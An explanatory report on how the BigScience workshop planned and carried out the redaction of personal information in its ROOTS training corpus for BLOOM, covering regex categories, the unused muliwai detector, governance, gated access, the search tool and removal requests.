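# How BigScience handled personal information in the ROOTS training data

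## What ROOTS was, and the privacy protection first planned for it

ROOTS (short for Responsible Open-science Open-collaboration Text Sources) is 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, a research collaboration, assembled it in 2021 and 2022 to train BLOOM, a large language model. Such models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and can then write, translate or answer questions. Much of the text in ROOTS came from the public web, so it contained names, addresses, phone numbers and other details about people who had never heard of the project. BigScience planned to use trained models to find such details in many languages, but in the end it ran a much simpler search-and-replace on only part of the corpus.

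The workshop began in May 2021 as a one-year open project, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), the paper that documents the dataset. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started it with French language-technology researchers after a French public body granted them time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 1,200 registered participants and 30 working groups, though only hundreds of people contributed directly to something the project released. The BLOOM model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The organisers wanted a model on the scale of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, but with open access and better documented training data.

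### Where the text came from

Participants chose the sources for 62% of the corpus. In a series of online events, they added 252 entries to a catalogue, including newspapers, book collections and existing research datasets. Others added Arabic datasets, computer code and lists of websites. This part of ROOTS is better documented than an ordinary web scrape, but a good deal of it is still web text. The team took the listed websites' pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected by an automated crawler. A significant share of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web-based corpus.

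The other 38% came from OSCAR, a multilingual text collection extracted from Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues explain that earlier language models had relied heavily on Common Crawl, so leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. They also report that the chosen sources left the project about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing budget. Native speakers then set filters for 13 languages to remove spam, pornography and machine-generated pages. These filters were meant to improve quality and did not specifically target well-written pages that contained private details.

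The same paper calls the use of Common Crawl a main limitation of the whole approach and "a point of tension" between comparability and the project's commitments to consent and privacy.

### Personal information, and why it matters in training text

In American usage, personally identifiable information, or PII, is information that can single out a person. NAV's *Identifying personal information in text*, a guide from the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, separates direct identifiers, such as a name or a phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination with other facts. A birth date doesn't identify anyone by itself, but combined with a village and an occupation it may fit only one person. European law uses a broader term, personal data, for any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, who is called the data subject. If a web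 page describes a named woman's illness, the whole description is personal data, although only her name identifies her directly.

BigScience at first defined PII broadly. The catalogue form asked volunteers which of three kinds of PII each proposed source was likely to contain. McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, who describe the form in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources*, based these categories on American health-privacy law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). "General" PII included names, addresses and dates of birth; "numeric" PII included phone numbers, IP addresses and medical record numbers; and "sensitive" PII included ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sex life. The form told volunteers to assume that a source contained PII and to justify any other answer, for instance by explaining that the text was fiction.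 The stated purpose was to remove the PII at a later stage of processing. The early plan therefore covered the hand-picked sources as well as OSCAR.

How much of this a program can find depends on the method. A regular expression is a written pattern of characters that a program searches for. A pattern for email addresses describes a run of letters or digits, an @ sign, another run, a full stop and a short ending. Regular expressions are fast and work well on anything with a fixed format, but they cannot distinguish "Rose" the person from "Rose" the flower. That requires named-entity recognition, in which a trained model uses context to mark the names of people, places and organisations. Neither method is much use for information under the "sensitive" heading, which may be an ordinary sentence about what someone believes.

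Anyone who obtains a corpus can search it for personal details. Early slides from BigScience gave the example of governments that target people for their political beliefs, gender or sexual orientation. A model trained on the corpus is a separate risk, because it can memorize passages and reproduce them word for word for a user who has never seen the corpus. Repeated text makes this worse, and crawled text contains a lot of repetition. When Laurençon and colleagues searched OSCAR for long passages that occurred more than once, they found that duplicates made up about 22% of the data on average. Removing duplicates reduces memorization, as they note, but a phone number that appears only once stays in the data.

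### What the Privacy working group asked for

Under BigScience's working-group charter, the Privacy group was to study the technology, policy, ethics and law of privacy in datasets and models, run a hackathon on personally identifiable information (PII), and carry out the "PII remediation" (removing or masking what the tools found) on the final training data. Hessie Jones, one of the group's chairs, listed its starting questions in *Introduction* (2022), the first post of a newsletter on privacy standards: what privacy means for the datasets and for the people the project's work affects, how to protect it, whether through policies, licences or technology, and what general rules BigScience itself should follow.

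The group looked for common ground among privacy laws around the world, then tied its principles to articles of the GDPR. It wanted informed consent from the people who create or collect data and from anyone the dataset identifies. It wanted people to be able to find out fairly easily whether they were in the dataset and to ask for their data to be removed or anonymised, which it called contestation. It reasoned that the right to be informed creates a duty to document how and why a dataset was made. It also cited the right to deletion, or "right to be forgotten", in Article 17.

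This statement describes the law a little loosely. The group cited Article 12(1) for the right of access, which is in Article 15, and consent is only one of six lawful grounds for using personal data under Article 6(1). The group's aims went further than the law required. They also conflicted with each other, because the group listed publishing a dataset in full as a form of transparency, and full publication is one of the worst things for the privacy of the people in the dataset.

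*Data Governance*, an early page by the BigScience organisers, suggests how the principles were meant to fit together. Anonymisation would leave no PII in the data, the project would need consent if any remained, and individuals could in any case ask to have their information removed. BigScience acknowledged there that doing all this for a large training corpus was an open problem. Consent was hardly practical for crawled text, where Laurençon and colleagues call it "next to impossible to identify individual contributors and ask for their consent". Even a complete list of contributors would omit the people they wrote about. The project therefore had to rely almost entirely on removing PII before training and handling removal requests afterwards.

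*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022), an article by four of the organisers, lists three efforts that focused explicitly on privacy. One was a governance framework that was supposed to let the project honour removal requests. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) sets out this framework in full. Another effort was a set of regular expressions that replaced some kinds of identifier in the OSCAR text. The most ambitious was to develop new tools to detect personal information in many languages, so that a project could reliably redact more kinds of it.

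### The hackathon

Work on the tools started with a two-month hackathon. BigScience organised it with AISC, a machine-learning community connected with the Canadian firm Aggregate Intellect, and Ontocord, a company whose co-founder Huu Nguyen was another chair of the Privacy group. Fifty-five participants created or annotated examples in their native languages, which were English, Mandarin, Arabic, Farsi, Portuguese, Yoruba, Swahili, Indonesian and Hindi. Developers use annotated text like this to train a detector and to test how well it works.

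The languages only partly matched the corpus, covering six of the 13 in the OSCAR portion of ROOTS. The list left out French and Spanish, the third and fourth largest languages in the whole corpus, but included Farsi, which BigScience had not picked for the model. The code repository, Aggregate Intellect's *PII Detection Code Developed by the AISC Community For BigScience Datasets*, has a different list of twelve language groups, which includes French, Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese but not Indonesian. A placeholder in its documentation describes the tagging of the data as "partially completed".

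Participants could also write detection rules, in a format that avoided some of the weaknesses of plain patterns. Each rule has a regular expression and a label for the text it matches. It can also specify which label the text must already have and which words must come before and after it. For example, a nine-digit number is much easier to classify when it follows the words "passport no." The program applies the rules in order and can run a group of them several times, so a later rule can correct an earlier one's errors.

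### Muliwai and why ROOTS went without it

Ontocord wrote the detection library, muliwai (Hawaiian for "river"), partly to support BigScience and the hackathon. It uses translation to check named-entity recognition, a procedure that Laurençon and colleagues describe in an appendix. To illustrate with an invented example, an Indonesian sentence might begin with "Dewi", which is both a woman's name and the word for a goddess.

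1. A model marks the names in the Indonesian sentence, and let us say it marks "Dewi" as a person. Muliwai uses a model made for the particular language or one that works across languages.
2. A translation model turns the sentence into a second language, for example English.
3. The library tests whether the mark survives. If the English has "Dewi" as a person's name, muliwai gives the first decision more weight. If the English has "the goddess", it gives it less.
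4. A model marks names afresh in the English sentence, where it may notice one that the Indonesian model missed.
5. The translation model puts the English back into Indonesian.
6. The library lines up this second Indonesian version with the original, whose wording will usually differ somewhat, and works out which words of the original correspond to the names found in English.

Muliwai also uses spaCy, a popular language-processing toolkit, and regular expressions. It has its own patterns for ages, email addresses, dates, times, home addresses, phone numbers and government-issued identifiers such as licence plates. Some of these patterns take the surrounding words into account.

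In theory the method works in more than a hundred languages. *Muliwai*, Ontocord's documentation for the code, lists 14 in which the developers had tried it, including every OSCAR language in ROOTS except English. Language coverage was therefore probably not the obstacle.

Laurençon and colleagues give three reasons for leaving muliwai out of the final pipeline. The first is the scale of the data. A regular expression needs one quick pass over the text, whereas muliwai uses neural networks to tag and translate every sentence at least twice. The OSCAR portion alone was about 600 gigabytes.

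They also could not fully assess how the changes would affect the text's usefulness for training a language model, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Names are common in ordinary prose, and if a program replaces them, along with words it mistakes for names, with labels or invented substitutes, the model learns from sentences that nobody wrote. Jernite and colleagues report a similar argument over the plain regular expressions, where the working groups had to weigh the risk to data subjects against the need for the model to learn how people write numbers and dates.

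The last reason was that the supercomputer allocation had a deadline, and the training data had to be ready in time. The team settled for regular expressions alone.

Poor accuracy is not among the three reasons, but the paper reports neither muliwai's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) nor its recall (the share of real cases that it detected), so there is no way to tell how much more it would have caught. Ontocord warns that its library is "NOT intended as a production ready general PII protection engine". The wider field had no finished alternative either. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (2023) compared automatic detection with regular expressions on two other large corpora, C4 and the Pile, and identified shortcomings in existing methods. Muliwai would most likely have removed many names that stayed in ROOTS, but it is unclear whether it would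 have done so reliably in all those languages.

### What became of the tools

BigScience had not used muliwai, but released it as open-source code. Ontocord later moved the original text-augmentation functions to another repository and kept muliwai only for experiments with PII. The developer huu4ontocord (2021) retired *create_pii_dataset*, the code that had produced the hackathon's dataset, and pointed users to muliwai instead. BigScience's *pii_processing* (2021), the reference code for the hackathon, received its last update in October 2022. The annotated examples might have been the most useful product for anyone building a detector in Yoruba or Swahili, but Jernite and colleagues wrote in June 2022 that they were still designing a strategy for releasing them.

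By then part of the Privacy group had moved on to a larger project, an open framework for handling privacy. Jones wrote in April 2022 that the tools could be useful outside BigScience, that open-source developers had no common way of handling privacy, and that the goal of an open framework had grown beyond the workshop. The new team included researchers and people who sold privacy software. In December 2022 it introduced PIISA, the Personally Identifiable Information Standard Architecture, which a Canadian non-profit of the same name now runs.

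Many programs for handling PII exist, but according to PIISA there is no practical way to combine them. The standard splits the job into blocks and defines the format of the data passed between them, so that a user could pair one developer's detector with another's redaction tool. The project's PIISA demonstration lets users label detected PII, blank it out, replace it with a stock value, or substitute invented data.

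The team wrote Python packages to demonstrate the specification, and has since marked an early one, PIISA's *Pii Extractor*, as obsolete in favour of two successors. The main repository has 53 commits and no published release. Two posts follow the December 2022 announcement in PIISA's newsletter, both about student projects at Trent University in Canada, one on customer-service records and the other on healthcare data.

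## How identifiers were redacted before training, and what was missed

After dropping muliwai, the team ran a script of regular expressions over the OSCAR text and replaced each match with a neutral label. Laurençon and colleagues list four categories:

- KEY covered numeric and alphanumeric identifiers, such as phone numbers, credit card numbers and hexadecimal hashes (long strings that programs use as fingerprints for files). The script skipped years and simple numbers.
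- EMAIL covered email addresses.
- USER covered social media handles.
- IP_ADDRESS covered the numeric addresses of devices on the internet, in both the older IPv4 format and the newer IPv6.

This is a good deal narrower than the catalogue form. The script had no category for names, addresses, dates of birth, religion or health.

The workshop's accounts don't match completely. Jernite and colleagues wrote in June 2022 that email addresses received the label for users, while the corpus paper gives them a separate label. The June account may be a mistake, or it may describe an earlier version of the script. A later description of the corpus's search tool lists ages, addresses and licence plates among the items obscured. That list matches the patterns in muliwai, which never ran on the corpus.

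### What the patterns look for

The corpus paper refers readers to its Appendix C for the regular expressions, but that appendix describes the filters for spam and low-quality pages. The redaction code has its own folder in *data-preparation*, BigScience's public repository for building ROOTS. The code's dependencies include a pattern-matching library and a package for checking that strings are well formed, but no neural-network toolkit.

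BigCode, a project modelled on BigScience that trains models to write computer code, needed to redact its own data in 2022. According to BigCode's *pii-lib*, the project adapted its email and IP address patterns from the BigScience pipeline. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) prints the adapted versions in full, though BigScience's originals may differ in detail. The email pattern looks for the usual shape of an address. The match must begin at the start of the text or just after a space, a punctuation mark or a Chinese character, and the same kinds of boundary must follow it. Chinese characters are included because Chinese has no spaces between words, so an address can directly follow a word.

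Somebody who writes "marta dot quill at example dot com" to avoid spam also avoids this pattern, because there is no @ sign.

The IPv4 pattern matches four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by full stops, a format that software version numbers can share. When BigCode tried the pattern on code, matches made of four single digits were mostly version numbers, so BigCode ignored them unless the word "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters.

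### The argument over what to redact

Jernite and colleagues report that the working groups' argument over how to handle numbers and dates tested the workshop's practice of deciding by consensus. The decision depended heavily on how precise the available tools were, since an imprecise rule would remove ordinary numbers along with the identifiers. The groups settled on patterns that did not redact dates, so dates of birth also stayed in the data.

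*Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* suggests that the concern about precision was reasonable. Two of its authors, Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, had also led the work on the ROOTS patterns. The researchers ran a different set of regular expressions over all of C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents, and compared them with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with trained models. For each method, they then checked a random sample of 200 detections of each type.

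They scored the sample in two ways. Precision required both the right label and a reasonable match with the real identifier. Overlap ignored the label and measured how closely the detected text coincided with any real personal information, averaged over all detections.

| Type | Precision, patterns | Precision, Presidio | Overlap, patterns | Overlap, Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 74.5% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
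| Phone number | 67.5% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| IP address | 38.5% | 26.0% | 49.8% | 25.9% |
| International bank account number | 7.5% | 98.5% | 15.2% | 98.5% |
| Credit card number | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| US social security number | 0% | 0% | 24.7% | 46.3% |
| Name | none | 52.0% | none | 52.3% |

For ROOTS, overlap is probably the more useful measure. Mistaking a phone number for a card number lowers precision here, but ROOTS would have replaced both with KEY. Even so, most of the apparent card numbers were not personal information of any kind. They included ISBNs, article numbers and manufacturers' part numbers. Presidio did much better on international bank account numbers because these contain check digits, which let a program reject strings that only have the right format. The study's own patterns did not verify the check digits.

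Broadening the redaction to include names could have damaged the text. The authors couldn't write a useful regular expression for names. Presidio flagged 1.44 billion strings in C4 as names, about four per document, but only around half of the sampled detections were correct. Replacing every detection would have put a label in the wrong place roughly 700 million times. This result comes from one tool on English text, and muliwai's translation step might have improved on it.

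### Which parts of the corpus the script covered

The script ran only on the filtered OSCAR text. Jernite and colleagues explain that the organisers thought this general web crawl carried the highest privacy risk of their sources. OSCAR made up about 0.6 of the 1.6 terabytes in ROOTS, so about 1 terabyte went into training without this kind of redaction.

A lot of the remaining terabyte was low-risk, such as United Nations documents, patents and old books. But it also included these sources:

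- The pages that the team took from Common Crawl by domain came to about 39 gigabytes, three quarters of it in Spanish.
- WuDao supplied much of the 261 gigabytes of Simplified Chinese.
- Smaller crawls supplied Catalan and Basque text, and the Nepali text included an extract from Common Crawl.
- Code from GitHub and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, came to about 175 gigabytes.

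The web sources in this list are hard to distinguish from OSCAR on privacy grounds. OSCAR came from Common Crawl's February 2021 snapshot, and the pages chosen by domain came from 18 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 and 2021. A phone number on the same page could therefore have been redacted in one part of ROOTS and left in another.

Code can contain personal information too. Programmers often put their names and email addresses at the top of a file, and sometimes leave passwords in it by accident. Ben Allal and colleagues ran their tools over 64 million Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack, BigCode's collection of openly licensed code. They found 8.5 million apparent email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys in nearly 6% of the files. ROOTS used a different selection of GitHub code, so its rate may differ, but there is no obvious reason for it to be close to zero.

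### Deduplication as a privacy measure

The team also removed duplicates from OSCAR, mainly because research had found that models perform better without them. Removing duplicates also reduces memorization.

OSCAR's creators had already removed exact copies. To find near-copies, the BigScience team used SimHash, which turns each document into a short fingerprint, with similar documents getting similar fingerprints. Documents counted as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in only a few positions (the threshold was four). This picked out about 0.7% of documents on average. SimHash compares which short sequences occur in a text and mostly ignores their order, so long documents tend to look alike even when they are not. For documents over 6,000 characters, the team therefore searched for long shared passages using a suffix array, a sorted index of the text that places repeated passages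 next to each other. This search found the 22% of duplicated data.

If the same signature with a phone number appeared under fifty different short forum posts, neither method would remove many of the copies, because the posts as a whole are too different for SimHash and too short for the passage search.

Participants chose cleaning steps separately for each hand-picked dataset. One step deleted any line of at least 15 characters that appeared ten or more times in the dataset, and another, for newspaper sites, deleted any line that appeared twice. These steps were meant to remove menus and other template text, but they would also have removed a contact line repeated at the foot of every page. This gave some incidental protection to text that the redaction script never touched.

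GitHub code got the least protection. The team removed only exact copies from it, and Laurençon and colleagues found that almost 32% of the remaining code data was near-duplicates. If a developer's email address is in a file that dozens of other projects have copied with small changes, the model may be trained on it dozens of times.

### One forum post, before and after

Suppose that OSCAR contained this invented post:

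> Hi all, I'm Marta Quill. I drive a bus for the Ardmoor school district, and in 2019 I found out I have multiple sclerosis. Has anyone here kept a driving job? I'm at 14 Mill Lane if you're local, otherwise ring 212-555-0142, write to marta.quill@example.com or message @martaquill.

If every pattern worked as intended, the model would train on this:

> Hi all, I'm Marta Quill. I drive a bus for the Ardmoor school district, and in 2019 I found out I have multiple sclerosis. Has anyone here kept a driving job? I'm at 14 Mill Lane if you're local, otherwise ring KEY, write to EMAIL or message USER.

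The script leaves 2019 in place because it is a year, and 14 because it is a simple number. It has no category for names, street addresses, employers or illnesses, so a reader can still learn from the post who Marta is, where she lives, who employs her and what illness she has. Under European law, nearly all of the post is still her personal data.

The redaction does have some value, because a stranger can't phone or email her from this copy of the post and a model can't learn her number from it. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* found that almost 2.5% of Presidio's detections in C4 had another type of personal information within 200 characters, often a name beside something else. Removing a phone number means the text no longer links it to a name, even if the name stays.

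Marta could still be identified if her name were removed as well, because the district presumably has only one bus driver at 14 Mill Lane. Far less specific facts can also be enough to identify someone. The same paper cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that gender, date of birth and postal code together identify 87% of people in the United States. To protect Marta properly, a program would have to recognise that an ordinary sentence about her job and another about her street together point to one person.

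If the post had been in one of the unredacted sources, the model would have been trained on it with the phone number, email address and handle intact. Laurençon and colleagues mention, in a discussion of unusual formatting, that forum text in ROOTS can also include the user name and date of each message.

### How much the patterns caught

Laurençon and colleagues concede that their processing removed some kinds of PII but was "still far from exhaustive". They don't report the script's precision or recall, or how many replacements it made. The best available evidence of its accuracy comes from tests of related patterns.

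Ben Allal and colleagues tested BigCode's tools on 400 code files in which twelve volunteers had marked the personal information. The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 secret keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach online services and servers. Precision and recall were both above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80%, but recall was only slightly above 50%. BigCode detected keys with separate software, so the result is weak evidence about BigScience's KEY category, which mostly covered phone and card numbers.

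These figures probably overstate how well the patterns work. BigCode picked the 400 files from a larger set by searching for likely personal information, partly with regular expressions, and it searched for IP addresses with the same pattern that it later tested. It also ran its first detection tools over the annotated files to help correct the volunteers' mistakes. An address in a form that no pattern matched was less likely to be included in the test. The test also doesn't measure how well the patterns work on prose in Arabic, Hindi or Vietnamese.

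Language and country matter most for phone numbers. The phone pattern in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* matches three digits, then three, then four, as in North America. It doesn't match a French number written in the usual five pairs, such as 06 12 34 56 78. BigScience may well have written a broader pattern, since it had 13 languages to cover, but nobody has published a test by language. The study of C4 couldn't measure recall either, because someone would have had to mark every piece of personal information in a large sample, including any that both methods missed.

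Planting invented identifiers in the text and counting how many survive takes less work as a way to estimate recall. *CyberCane* (2026), a paper on detecting phishing emails, did this with a rule-based redactor and 200 test emails. The redactor removed every instance of six structured types of identifier. It also caught every date in three common formats, but none with the day first. It missed house numbers on streets whose names ended in either of two suffixes missing from its list, and it missed every IP address because it had no rule for them. Of the 26,075 emails it cleaned for the study, 690 still contained an IP address.

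Rules tend to fail in this all-or-nothing way, so an average can hide a format or country that they miss completely. BigScience could have tested each of its 13 OSCAR languages this way without exposing anyone's real details, although its deadline left little time.

### What later detectors changed

BigCode soon moved from regular expressions to a trained detector. It paid 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to mark personal information in about 12,000 code samples. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that the resulting model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 90% for names, email addresses and IP addresses, and 73% for passwords. The model beat the regular expressions on all three types of information they covered, and BigCode then ran it over its full training dataset.

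That weakens BigScience's first objection to muliwai, which concerned the scale of the data. By 2023, a neural detector could process a large training set, at least without muliwai's translation steps.

BigCode's choice of replacements partly addresses the worry about damaged text. Ben Allal and colleagues replaced each email address with a random one at example.com, so the model could still learn what an address looks like. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes replacing the names of people in online discussions with numbered ones, such as username_1, which keeps it clear who is replying to whom. But if the detector mistakes a version number for an IP address, replacing it with a realistic address still puts an error in the training data.

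Regular expressions also remained in use. The StarCoder 2 project removed only email addresses from scientific preprints, using SantaCoder's regular expression, which derives from BigScience's. But it ran its trained detector on code and on Stack Overflow, the largest Stack Exchange site. BigScience had left material of both kinds unredacted in ROOTS.

BigCode's detector was trained on code in 31 programming languages, so its results don't carry over to web pages in 46 human languages. Tools for ordinary prose can cover fewer languages than ROOTS would have needed. NVIDIA's *PII Identification and Removal*, the documentation for a tool that cleans training data, lists English as the supported language of the tool's standard module. It also describes a module that uses a large language model for redaction, but running such a model over every page would bring back the problem of scale.

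Some of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as an identifier. Inspectors checked crowd-workers' annotations in 300 files, and BigCode's *PII dataset* reports the results. The annotators had 99% precision and 97% recall for email addresses, 74% precision and 86% recall for usernames, and only 53% precision and 51% recall for miscellaneous ID numbers. BigCode left the ID class out when it trained the detector. BigScience's KEY and USER categories included similar identifiers, and its patterns could detect them only by the shape of the string.

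## Who could see the data, and how people could ask for removal

The redaction left many personal details in ROOTS, so the people concerned depended on restricted access to the corpus and a way to have their details removed. BigScience planned both in its data governance framework, which Jernite and colleagues set out in a paper.

### The governance framework

The framework has six roles:

| Role | Task | Example |
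|---|---|---|
| Rights-holder | Decides whether and how others may use the data | The author of a post, or a person it describes |
| Provider | Brings the data into the scheme | A newspaper or an archive |
| Host | Stores the data, controls access and handles removal requests | A non-profit institution in the region |
| Modeler | Uses the data to build or study models | A research team |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the others together and supplies standard contracts and tools | A body with representatives of every role |
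| Helper | Advises on the law and on the interests of affected groups | Lawyers and advocacy groups |

One institution can have several roles. The paper also uses an older term, "data custodian", for an institution that holds data and is responsible for it. Here, that is mainly the host.

Every transfer of data needs an agreement, and each party must pass on the conditions it accepted along with any it adds. Suppose a radio station in Mombasa gives transcripts of its Swahili phone-in programmes to a university archive in Nairobi, for research only. A team in Paris that wants to train a model on them must accept the station's condition, any that the archive adds, and a ban on sharing the data further. If a caller later finds her medical history in a transcript, she can ask the archive to delete it. The Paris team may have to replace its copy after a fixed period, so the deletion should eventually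 take effect there too.

A person asking for removal deals with an archive that hosts the data in their own country, because it is more likely to share their idea of a reasonable request and is subject to the same law. In their June 2022 article, Jernite and colleagues note that it was still an open question how far data protection laws such as the GDPR apply abroad. They add that a nearby host can better judge whether a proposed use fits what the data provider intended.

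The ban on redistributing data is essential because a host can delete only its own copy, and unredacted copies of a dataset may circulate for years.

### Reproducible research without open data

Researchers often publish their datasets so that others can repeat an experiment on exactly the same text. Removal requests make this harder because the text changes whenever someone's information is removed. The organisers answered that they "do not equate inclusive or reproducible research with open data".

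The organisers argued that using only freely shareable text would exclude communities that want to take part in research but keep control of their material. The governance paper mentions Indigenous communities, some of which worry that others will exploit their knowledge once it is on Wikipedia under an open licence. The organisers also thought that outsiders could check much of the work using standard visualisations and summaries of the data, and could apply to see the text itself for a specific purpose.

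The case for including such communities is convincing where a provider would otherwise refuse to share anything. It is weaker for crawled pages, because their writers never had the chance to refuse.

The workshop's own experience suggests that summaries are useful but limited. While cleaning the pages chosen by domain, Laurençon and colleagues saw from estimated dataset sizes that one step was removing a lot of text. They had to read examples to confirm that it was deleting the body of news articles, which the program had mistaken for template text because the same articles appeared at several web addresses. An outside researcher with only the charts might have missed this.

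Removing documents probably does little harm to reproducibility. ROOTS has nearly 600 million documents, so an experiment repeated without a few thousand of them should give almost the same result.

### What BigScience carried out

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki et al., 2023) describes the governance of ROOTS as a "partial implementation" of the framework. The parts it lists are agreements with data custodians, documentation of the sources, privacy tools, and access to subsets of the data for particular purposes.

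The list does not include regional hosts. In June 2022 the organisers were still setting up the organisation that was supposed to keep the corpus accessible after the workshop. The corpus ended up on the Hugging Face Hub rather than with a network of institutions close to the speakers of each language.

The governance paper uses Hugging Face's dataset repository as an example of a public repository, where the people who submit a dataset are responsible for governing it. It concludes that in such repositories it is difficult or practically impossible to ensure that people consent to the use of their data and can contest it. BigScience did, however, control access to its own area of the hub, which most submitters don't do.

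The workshop also drafted a contract, the *DATA PROVIDER-HOST AGREEMENT*. The governance paper reprints version 0.1, in which the host agrees to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove personal data before using a dataset. The provider chooses how widely the host may share the data. The options range from no public release to full publication under an open licence, and include release after anonymisation and release to users who promise not to pass the data on.

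The draft has no clause on removal requests from people who appear in the text. The closest clause requires the host to stop using data while a legal claim about it is unresolved. That would be less helpful to someone who finds her old forum post in the data and has no lawyer.

### The gated release

Laurençon and colleagues announced a preliminary release of "a large subset" of ROOTS, open to people who committed to the BigScience ethical charter. Piktus and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the full dataset was open to members of the BigScience Data organisation on the Hugging Face hub, which researchers could still apply to join. In *How to download all of the BigScience corpus?*, a user of Hugging Face's forum asked whether the files on the hub were the whole corpus or only the subset, and had found no easy way to download them all.

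Access to an individual subset is fairly lightly restricted. Any visitor can see the list of files, but to open them a visitor has to log in, share contact details and agree to abide by BigScience's charter. An archived copy of the page from January 2025 still lists these requirements, though access may have changed since then. The same requirements appear on BigScience's *ROOTS Subset*, the page for the low-risk United Nations documents, so BigScience evidently did not reserve them for its most sensitive sources.

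The charter states BigScience's values and divides them into intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake, and extrinsic values, which support the intrinsic ones and can change more easily. One intrinsic value is equal access to the project's products without discrimination. Laurençon and colleagues also name openness, reproducibility, and a responsibility to consider the work's social and legal context.

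A promise to uphold these values is much vaguer than the contract the framework called for. The public notice does not ban users from passing copies on or require them to replace an old copy after a deletion. The contact details may be more useful than the promise, since BigScience could in principle use them to ask everyone who had opened a subset to delete a document.

### Privacy and licensing

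BigScience had both privacy and licensing reasons to restrict access. Licensing protects whoever owns the rights to a text, while privacy protects the people it describes, who often don't own those rights. Laurençon and colleagues call the legal status of scraped datasets "extremely unclear" in many jurisdictions. They explain that fair use generally protects academic researchers, but that not every country recognises it and it may not cover research by companies.

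There was little licensing reason to restrict access to the GitHub code, because a bug had led the team to keep only code under the GPL, a family of licences that lets anyone redistribute the code on the same terms. But there was still a privacy reason, since nobody had redacted personal information from the code.

A newspaper could allow BigScience to publish its whole archive, but it could not waive the privacy rights of a private person named in a court report. A new agreement or an expired copyright can remove the licensing reason for restricting access to a text while leaving the privacy reason in place.

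### The unredacted copy

BigScience ran its redaction script on the OSCAR text before training, but according to Piktus and colleagues "the dataset itself still contains unredacted text", so the privacy reason for restricting access was stronger than an applicant might have guessed. Anyone with access to the stored OSCAR text could have read the phone number, email address and handle in the invented forum post by Marta Quill, although the text used to train BLOOM would have had only labels in their place.

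There are good reasons to keep the original text, but BigScience could have kept it privately and still given ordinary applicants the redacted version. If a script mistakes a part number for a phone number and redacts it, nobody can restore it from the redacted version. A developer with a better detector also needs the original to measure what the old one missed.

### The ROOTS Search Tool

The search tool was a compromise between keeping the corpus closed and publishing it. Anyone could search all of ROOTS through a web page, without applying for access, but could see only short extracts.

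By default the search is fuzzy. The team divided the corpus into about 2.2 billion snippets of at most 128 words, and the tool ranks them by how well their words match the query, giving rare words more weight. For an exact search, the user puts the query in quotation marks. The tool searches the whole corpus, in every language, using the same kind of sorted index the team used to find duplicates. It shows the number of matches and some of the words around each one.

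An improved version of the BigScience script redacts personal information from search results before they appear. Coloured labels mark what it removed, so a user who searches for "gmail.com" can see that the corpus contains email addresses without reading them. Users can also flag a result and explain why they think it infringes somebody's privacy or intellectual property.

The search tool's main benefit for people in the data is that they can look themselves up. Piktus and colleagues suggest that people search for their own name or a specific detail such as an email address, and describe this as the first step towards asking for removal. Few people whose words end up in a training corpus can search it this way. However, a search with no results is only weak reassurance, because exact search depends on capital letters and punctuation. Someone whose phone number appears with hyphens would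 miss it if they typed spaces instead.

"The ROOTS Search Tool: Data Transparency for LLMs" acknowledges that the tool can accidentally expose personal information and can help a malicious user gather facts from several sources, which would be harder with only the raw text. The redaction and short snippets are meant to reduce the risk.

The snippets do more to prevent copying of the corpus than to protect people's privacy. The median document in ROOTS is 1,129 bytes long, a little under 200 words in English, so one snippet can contain most of it. Marta's whole post would fit in one. The redaction also hides personal details only in the results and does not stop anyone from searching for them. A stranger who already had Marta's phone number could enter it and find her post, with the number masked but her name, street and illness visible.

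How much this adds to the risk depends on whether the original page is still online. If it is, an ordinary search engine may find it anyway. If Marta has persuaded the forum to delete it, ROOTS may be one of the few places where a stranger can still search its text.

### What happened to a removal request

A person who found their own post with the search tool could flag it. Piktus and colleagues explain that at that stage the flags were meant mainly for research on how groups could govern data together. They don't report how many flags or removals there were.

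Deleting the post would not have been technically difficult. Each search result has an identifier that gives the dataset's name, the document's number and the snippet's position, so a host could find the document directly. Finding someone responsible for deleting it would have been harder. The workshop's governance structure "operated only for its duration", and the workshop had ended by the time the paper came out in February 2023. According to the paper, a future project with the same hosts and agreements could use the flags to honour removal requests. Marta would have had to wait for such a project, which might never start.

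Marta might also want the original page taken down. Laurençon and colleagues describe a metadata field that was supposed to let users trace each document to its source, but Piktus and colleagues found the metadata inconsistent and had web addresses only for the pages chosen by domain. Marta's post came from OSCAR, so the tool would not give her a link to it. Even if she found the page and the forum deleted it, copies could remain in Common Crawl's archive and on the computers of people who had downloaded the corpus.

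None of this would change BLOOM, because deleting a document from the training data does not alter a trained model's weights, or parameters. Under the draft contract, when an agreement ends, both sides must stop using the data within 14 days and then delete it, but any "Derived Work" already completed is unaffected. The contract defines that as anything created using the data, which would include a trained model.

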